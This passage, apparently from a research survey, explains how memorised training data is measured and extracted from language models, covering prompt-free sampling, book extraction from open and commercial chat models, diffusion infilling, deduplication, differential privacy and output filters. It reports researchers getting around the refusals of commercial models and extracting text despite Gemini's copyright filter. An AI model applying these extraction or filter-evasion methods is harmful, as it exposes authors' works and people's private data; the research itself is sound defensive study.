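The cinema exercise comes from *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, in which Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used prompt-free samples to estimate what kinds of text 92 base models were trained on. They generated 5,000 to 10,000 samples from each model at a temperature of 1 and sorted them into broad categories. To check the method, they took the models trained on one of three public datasets and correlated each category's share of the samples with its share of the training data.

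| Category | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.92 |
| Reference works | 0.83 |
| Academic writing | 0.82 |
| Code | 0.68 |
| Books | 0.37 |

A high correlation means that models trained on a larger share of web text tended to produce a larger share of web-like text, though the two shares were not necessarily equal. The models were trained on only three datasets, so the evidence for the correlations is less varied than the number of models suggests.

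*Data Mixing Agent* (2025) compared the shares directly for five Pythia models, using samples from the start token alone. It measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two mixes are identical:

divergence = Σ P(topic) × log(P(topic) / Q(topic))

With 2,000 samples, the divergence was below 0.1 for four of the five models. That is fairly close, but still allows sizeable errors. If half of a corpus were code and the estimate were 71%, the divergence would be just under 0.1.

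Errors in sorting the samples can distort such estimates too. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, correct for these by first running their classifier on texts of known origin. Suppose it recognises 90% of code but also mistakes 20% of web pages for code. If it labels 34% of a model's samples as code, and c is the true share, then

0.9c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.34

which gives c = 0.20. With more categories, the method solves the same kind of problem for all of them at once.

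Luo and colleagues prompted the models with neutral text and compared the results with the developers' published breakdowns of the training data. Their measure is overlap, which is 100% for a perfect estimate and falls by one point for every percentage point assigned to the wrong category. With six broad categories, the overlap was 94% to 95% for the first LLaMA models and OLMo 1B, and 79% for Amber. It was 62% to 66% with 17 categories, and 30% with 87 programming languages. In the last test, the estimated share of Java in the training data of StarCoder, a model for writing code, was zero, when the actual share was 13%.

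The best scores are less impressive than they look, because most general-purpose models have similar mixes of training data. LLaMA and OLMo 1B both got about 81% of their data from the web. Assuming that LLaMA had the same mix as OLMo, without taking any samples, would give an overlap of 91%. The correction for sorting errors added less than two points for these models.

The method did worst on small categories. Scientific papers from one large archive made up 2.5% of LLaMA 7B's data, but the method estimated 0.07%. For OLMo 3, which the researchers had kept aside as a final test, it estimated that books made up 3.4% of the data, while the actual share was 12.6%.

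Document length may partly explain why books are hard to measure. Developers usually state the proportions of their training data in tokens, but sampling from the start token draws whole documents. If a corpus is half books and half web pages by tokens, with 120,000 tokens in each book and 500 in each page, it contains 240 pages for every book. A model that reproduced this mix of documents perfectly would start a book in only one of 241 samples, although books supplied half of its training text.

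A prompt's wording can reduce the overlap even more than its length can. For OLMo 1B, the overlap was 94% with neutral prompts but only 23% with explanatory prompts, probably because explanatory prompts elicit particular kinds of text.

Luo and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-2 with 5%, 10% and 20% toxic text, then estimated those shares at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. The estimates rose with the real shares, so an inspector could use them to decide which of several models to examine first. But each estimate was two to three percentage points too high, so an estimate of 2% would not prove that a model had seen any toxic text.

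Luo and colleagues warn that post-training can move a model's output further from its original training mix. This warning applies to all 16 of Kwon and Zou's models. GPT-OSS may write so much mathematics and code because its pretraining data contained a lot of both, because its developers emphasised them in post-training, or because some of the openings, such as "Let's think step by step", resemble the start of a worked solution. Samples from the finished model are not enough to tell these causes apart. Comparing them with samples from GPT-OSS's base model would help, but OpenAI has not released it.

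## What prompt-free sampling misses, and what reduces it

Sampling from the start token finds only the memorised text that a model is likely to generate without a prompt. The searcher cannot choose a document, and the model seldom reaches the middle of a long text by chance.

A model could in principle reach a memorised passage on page 200 of a novel by generating the preceding 199 pages, but one sample would almost never do so without an error. The model is more likely to produce the passage by generating a web page that quotes it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* describes two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that all seven of the largest models tested had memorised. Both contain famous lines that many websites repeat. Prompt-free sampling might find such lines through pages of quotations, but most of the novel can't be reached this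 way. Some memorised passages are also so improbable that no realistic number of samples would produce them, even if the model were given their real opening.

### What part of a book adds to the prompt

The same study measured how much more a searcher can recover when they already have the book's text. It tested 14 models that anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. The researchers used the same sliding window that Cooper and colleagues later used on *The Da Vinci Code*. They counted part of a book as extractable if it fell within a 50-token passage that the model would produce with a probability of at least 0.1% when given the preceding 50 tokens.

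Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, with Llama 3.1 70B the main exception. About 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was extractable from it, as was practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. For 43% of the Harry Potter book, the model would produce the right 50 tokens at least half the time. Yet when the researchers drew passages at random from all of Books3, only about 0.6% were extractable from this model. A low average over many books therefore doesn't rule out that a model has memorised a few of them almost entirely.

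Recovering a whole book this way requires supplying at least half of its text as prompts, so the method can measure memorisation but would be a poor way to obtain a book. Longer prompts also made more text extractable. About 12.5% of *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens.

The researchers ran the same test on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published in 2025, after the model's training, to check whether 800 tokens of context make any novel easier to guess. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, none of it was extractable at any prompt length. The extra context helped the model only with text it had memorised.

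The near-exact copy of *Harry Potter* that Llama 3.1 70B generated also comes from this study. The researchers prompted the model with the start token followed by six tokens of text, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and used beam search to generate the rest. The model tended to end the document after each chapter, so they replaced the end marker with the next chapter heading. They supplied nothing else from the book. The copy's similarity to the original was 0.992 out of 1. The researchers describe this as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

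Six tokens are very little compared with a book of about 80,000 words, but a searcher with only a start token doesn't have them. If each token had a perplexity of 20, like ordinary prose, the model would begin a sample with these six once in 64 million (20⁶) attempts. Beam search can't look for the opening either, because it returns the same text every time when given only the start token.

### Books from commercial chat models

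Extraction is harder from commercial chat models because they have safeguards and their users cannot choose beam search or see the model's probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, nevertheless recovered long passages from four such models available in mid-2025. The table gives their best results for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Complied with a plain request |
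|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | yes |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | no |

The researchers supplied a sentence or two from the book's opening and asked the model to continue the text exactly. For Claude and GPT-4.1, they first had to get around the models' refusals. Their later requests contained no text from the book, so everything after the opening came from the model. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order, which makes a chance match very unlikely. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, and none of the four models could continue even its opening.

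An opening sentence identifies the book to write and the instruction directs the model to copy it, but a start token provides neither kind of guidance. Even with both, most of the runs on the 13 older books recovered 10% or less. The settings also differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank the models by how much they had memorised.

GPT-4.1's low figure is particularly hard to interpret because the model refused to continue after the first chapter, having produced about 3,200 words of the book. The refusal doesn't show that the model hadn't memorised the rest. When Ahmed and colleagues started again from the first sentences of later chapters, they found memorised text that the original runs had missed.

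### Models that fill in blanks

Openings and continuations matter because most language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts with a text with some or all of its tokens blank, and fills them in over several steps, using the visible tokens on both sides. Its version of a near-empty prompt would be an entirely blank text, and a real opening is only one of many possible hints. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines extraction for any pattern of blanks. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026) compares several patterns on two models fine-tuned on the target texts for the experiment. Showing 25 tokens at each end of a 100-token passage recovered up to three times as many passages as showing the first 50. Blanking out only the personal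 details in emails, as in a redacted document, recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many of those details as giving a prefix. Luo and colleagues had found that diffusion models leaked less personal data than comparable left-to-right models in prefix tests, but that comparison understates the risk when someone has a redacted copy of the training data.

The number of steps also matters, because tokens filled in during the same step cannot depend on each other. Suppose a model has memorised the names Anna Berg and Carl Lund equally well. If it fills in the first name and surname at the same time, it mixes up the two people half the time. If it fills them in one after the other, it always writes one of the two memorised names. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed order of filling, more steps make an exact copy more likely, provided that correct context never makes a token harder to recover.

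### Removing duplicates from the training data

Developers can reduce copying by changing the training data or the training method, or by controlling what reaches the user. The simplest change to the data is to remove duplicates. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that a model is about 1,000 times as likely to generate a text that appears ten times in its training data as one that appears once, so removing the extra copies should greatly reduce copying.

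Lee and colleagues measured this effect in prompt-free output. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of C4, the large collection of web pages:

- the original
- a version without near-duplicate documents
- a version without repeated strings, in which any run of at least 50 tokens shared by two documents had been deleted from one of them

They then generated 100,000 samples of up to 512 tokens from each model and counted the tokens that belonged to an exact copy of at least 50 tokens.

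| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | Copied tokens after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Without near-duplicate documents | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Without repeated strings | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Removing duplicates from the training data cut copying by a factor of between 6 and 14, although only about 3% of the documents in C4 were near-duplicates and about 7% of the tokens belonged to repeated strings. The models trained on the cleaned data predicted unseen text as well as the original model or better. Lee and colleagues point out that the repeated part of a text may be its attribution, so a model trained after duplicates are removed could learn the text without learning who wrote it.

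Exact matching misses copies that differ in small ways. Much of the duplicated text in C4 came from templates, such as flight advertisements that differ only in their countries, dates and airports. If the differing words are close enough together, no matching run reaches 50 tokens.

The search for near-duplicates is meant to catch these cases, but it has a blind spot too. Comparing every pair among 360 million documents would take far too long, so the software first looks for pairs that share many five-word sequences:

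s = sequences found in both documents / sequences found in either document

chance of noticing the pair = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

Suppose two 200-word pages differ in four widely spaced words. Each page has 196 five-word sequences, and each changed word alters five of them, so the pages share 176 of 216 distinct sequences. That makes s about 0.81, and the software is almost certain to detect the pair. With eight changed words, s falls to 0.66 and the chance of detection to about 11%, although 96% of the words are the same. If the eight words are evenly spaced, exact matching also fails. The software might still link the two pages through a third that resembles both, but many template pages will go undetected. Carlini and colleagues found in prefix tests that deduplication reduced memorisation in these same models, but they suggest that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will be imperfect.

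Both methods compare documents with each other, so neither removes a string that occurs many times on one page, like the random strings that GPT-2 memorised. They also leave in a phone number that appears on many otherwise different pages, because it is much shorter than 50 tokens.

### Limiting what the model can learn from each sequence

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one piece of training data can affect the finished model. Developers first choose the privacy unit, the piece they want to protect, such as a sequence of tokens or everything one person wrote. Let D be a training set and D′ the same set without one unit. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes S,

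P(S after training on D) ≤ e^ε × P(S after training on D′) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The smaller ε and δ are, the less the unit can matter.

The usual way to achieve this is to change the training step. For each sequence, the software calculates an adjustment to the model's parameters and shrinks it if it exceeds a fixed size. It then adds up the adjustments and adds random noise to the total. The size limit prevents any one sequence from having a large effect, and the noise hides the small effect that remains.

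Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, training on a sequence can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most about 7.4, apart from the tiny δ. If a model trained without a certain sequence had a one-in-a-million chance of writing a phone number from it somewhere in 200,000 samples, training on the sequence could raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million. The factor does not grow with the number of samples, because the guarantee applies to the model itself.

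The guarantee weakens quickly when the same information occurs in several sequences. For k sequences, the factor becomes e²ᵏ, which is 55 for two sequences and about 1.2 million for seven. Multiplying a one-in-a-million chance by 1.2 million gives more than 1, so the formula sets no limit for a number that occurs in seven sequences. According to *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but it can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. A person whose address appears on several web pages therefore gets much less protection than the figure of 2 suggests.

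Duplicates cause the same problem. Google's sampling could put a document into the training mix up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. But it does cover repeats that deduplication leaves within a single 1,024-token sequence, because even a string that occurs there 100 times belongs to only one unit.

### How well VaultGemma resists extraction, and what it costs

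To test VaultGemma, Google took about a million passages from its training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and compared its output with the next 50. It found no exact copies and none within an edit distance of 10%. If the passages are representative, the true rate is probably below three in a million. Models trained without differential privacy already do fairly well on such tests. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports memorisation rates below 0.1% for models trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports much lower rates than for earlier models, though all of these models had some detectable memorisation.

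The test used real prefixes, and sampling from a start token tends to produce different text. Most of what current base models copy without a prompt is code, licences and other boilerplate, which occurs in many sequences and so gets little formal protection. The million passages presumably included some of this text, so the result is encouraging for it too. Sampling VaultGemma from the start token and searching its training data for the output would show whether it copies text without a prompt.

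This protection makes the model perform much worse. The table compares VaultGemma with a similar-sized model trained without differential privacy and with the largest GPT-2 model, from 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

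Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models were five years earlier. The gap is widest for facts, which is expected because the training method limits what a model can learn from any one sequence.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, studied how accurately a differentially private model writes about subjects it has not learned well. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles and checked each claim against the real article. On scientific subjects, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. VaultGemma had probably seen these articles in training, but it scored about the same as the largest GPT-2 (39.1%), which OpenAI trained before the articles existed.

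The researchers also taught the smallest GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, at various levels of noise. Without noise, the model learned a fact that occurred once in each of 15 passes over the data. With ε = 13 or less, it did not learn a fact that occurred 60 times in every pass. This experiment was tiny. VaultGemma does learn common facts with a stricter ε, because Google trained it on batches of about 518,000 sequences, which dilute the noise. Still, the experiment shows why the method cannot simply remove secrets and keep knowledge, since it treats a rare fact that users would want the same as a rare fact that someone wants to keep private.

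Ramesh and colleagues found that fine-tuning with differential privacy also spread the model's probability over more possible next tokens. That would make it harder for a model to stay on a memorised passage, but it also makes wrong words more likely. Using differential privacy only for fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, so anything the model memorised in pretraining may remain extractable.

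### Blocking the output

Deduplication and differential privacy have to be applied before or during training, but a company can still try to stop a finished model's memorised text from reaching the user. An output filter compares the model's text with a collection of protected text, or checks for patterns such as phone numbers, and blocks whatever matches. It can be very effective against long exact copies of known works, but it cannot match a document that is missing from its collection. A filter that requires 50 matching tokens in a row will also miss a copy in which every 40th token has been changed.

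Ahmed and colleagues encountered such a filter when they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The interface sometimes returned an empty response and a notice about reciting copyrighted material, but they still recovered three-quarters of the Harry Potter book. Refusals come from the model itself, which has learned to turn down certain requests. They did not prevent extraction in the Claude runs, but they limited the GPT-4.1 runs to the first chapter.

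A restricted interface limits what the searcher can do:

- Accepting only chat messages prevents prompt-free sampling.
- Withholding the model's probabilities prevents ranking by perplexity or by comparison with a smaller model, although a searcher can still look for the output in a large collection of web text.
- Fixing the decoding method rules out beam search.

These limits make extraction slower and less complete. They can also make a model look safer than it is, as ChatGPT's low copying rate did in 2023. When OpenAI blocked the prompt that had exposed the memorised text, it blocked one way of extracting it but did not remove it from the model.

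Filters and interfaces don't change the model's weights, the parameters that encode what it has memorised. If the weights leak or the company releases them, anyone can run the model without the filter and start it from any token. For the same reason, Lemley and Cooper treat the copyright status of a model as separate from that of its output. If the weights count legally as containing a copy of a book, making or downloading the model copies the book even if nobody asks for the text, though the copying might still qualify as fair use.

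Courts disagree on whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a work used to train it. In November 2025 a court in Munich found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of the photographs used to train it. American courts had not decided the question by mid-2026. Lemley and Cooper expect them to ask how easily someone can extract a work from the model. Under that test, a good filter might help a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but it would do little for one that publishes the weights.
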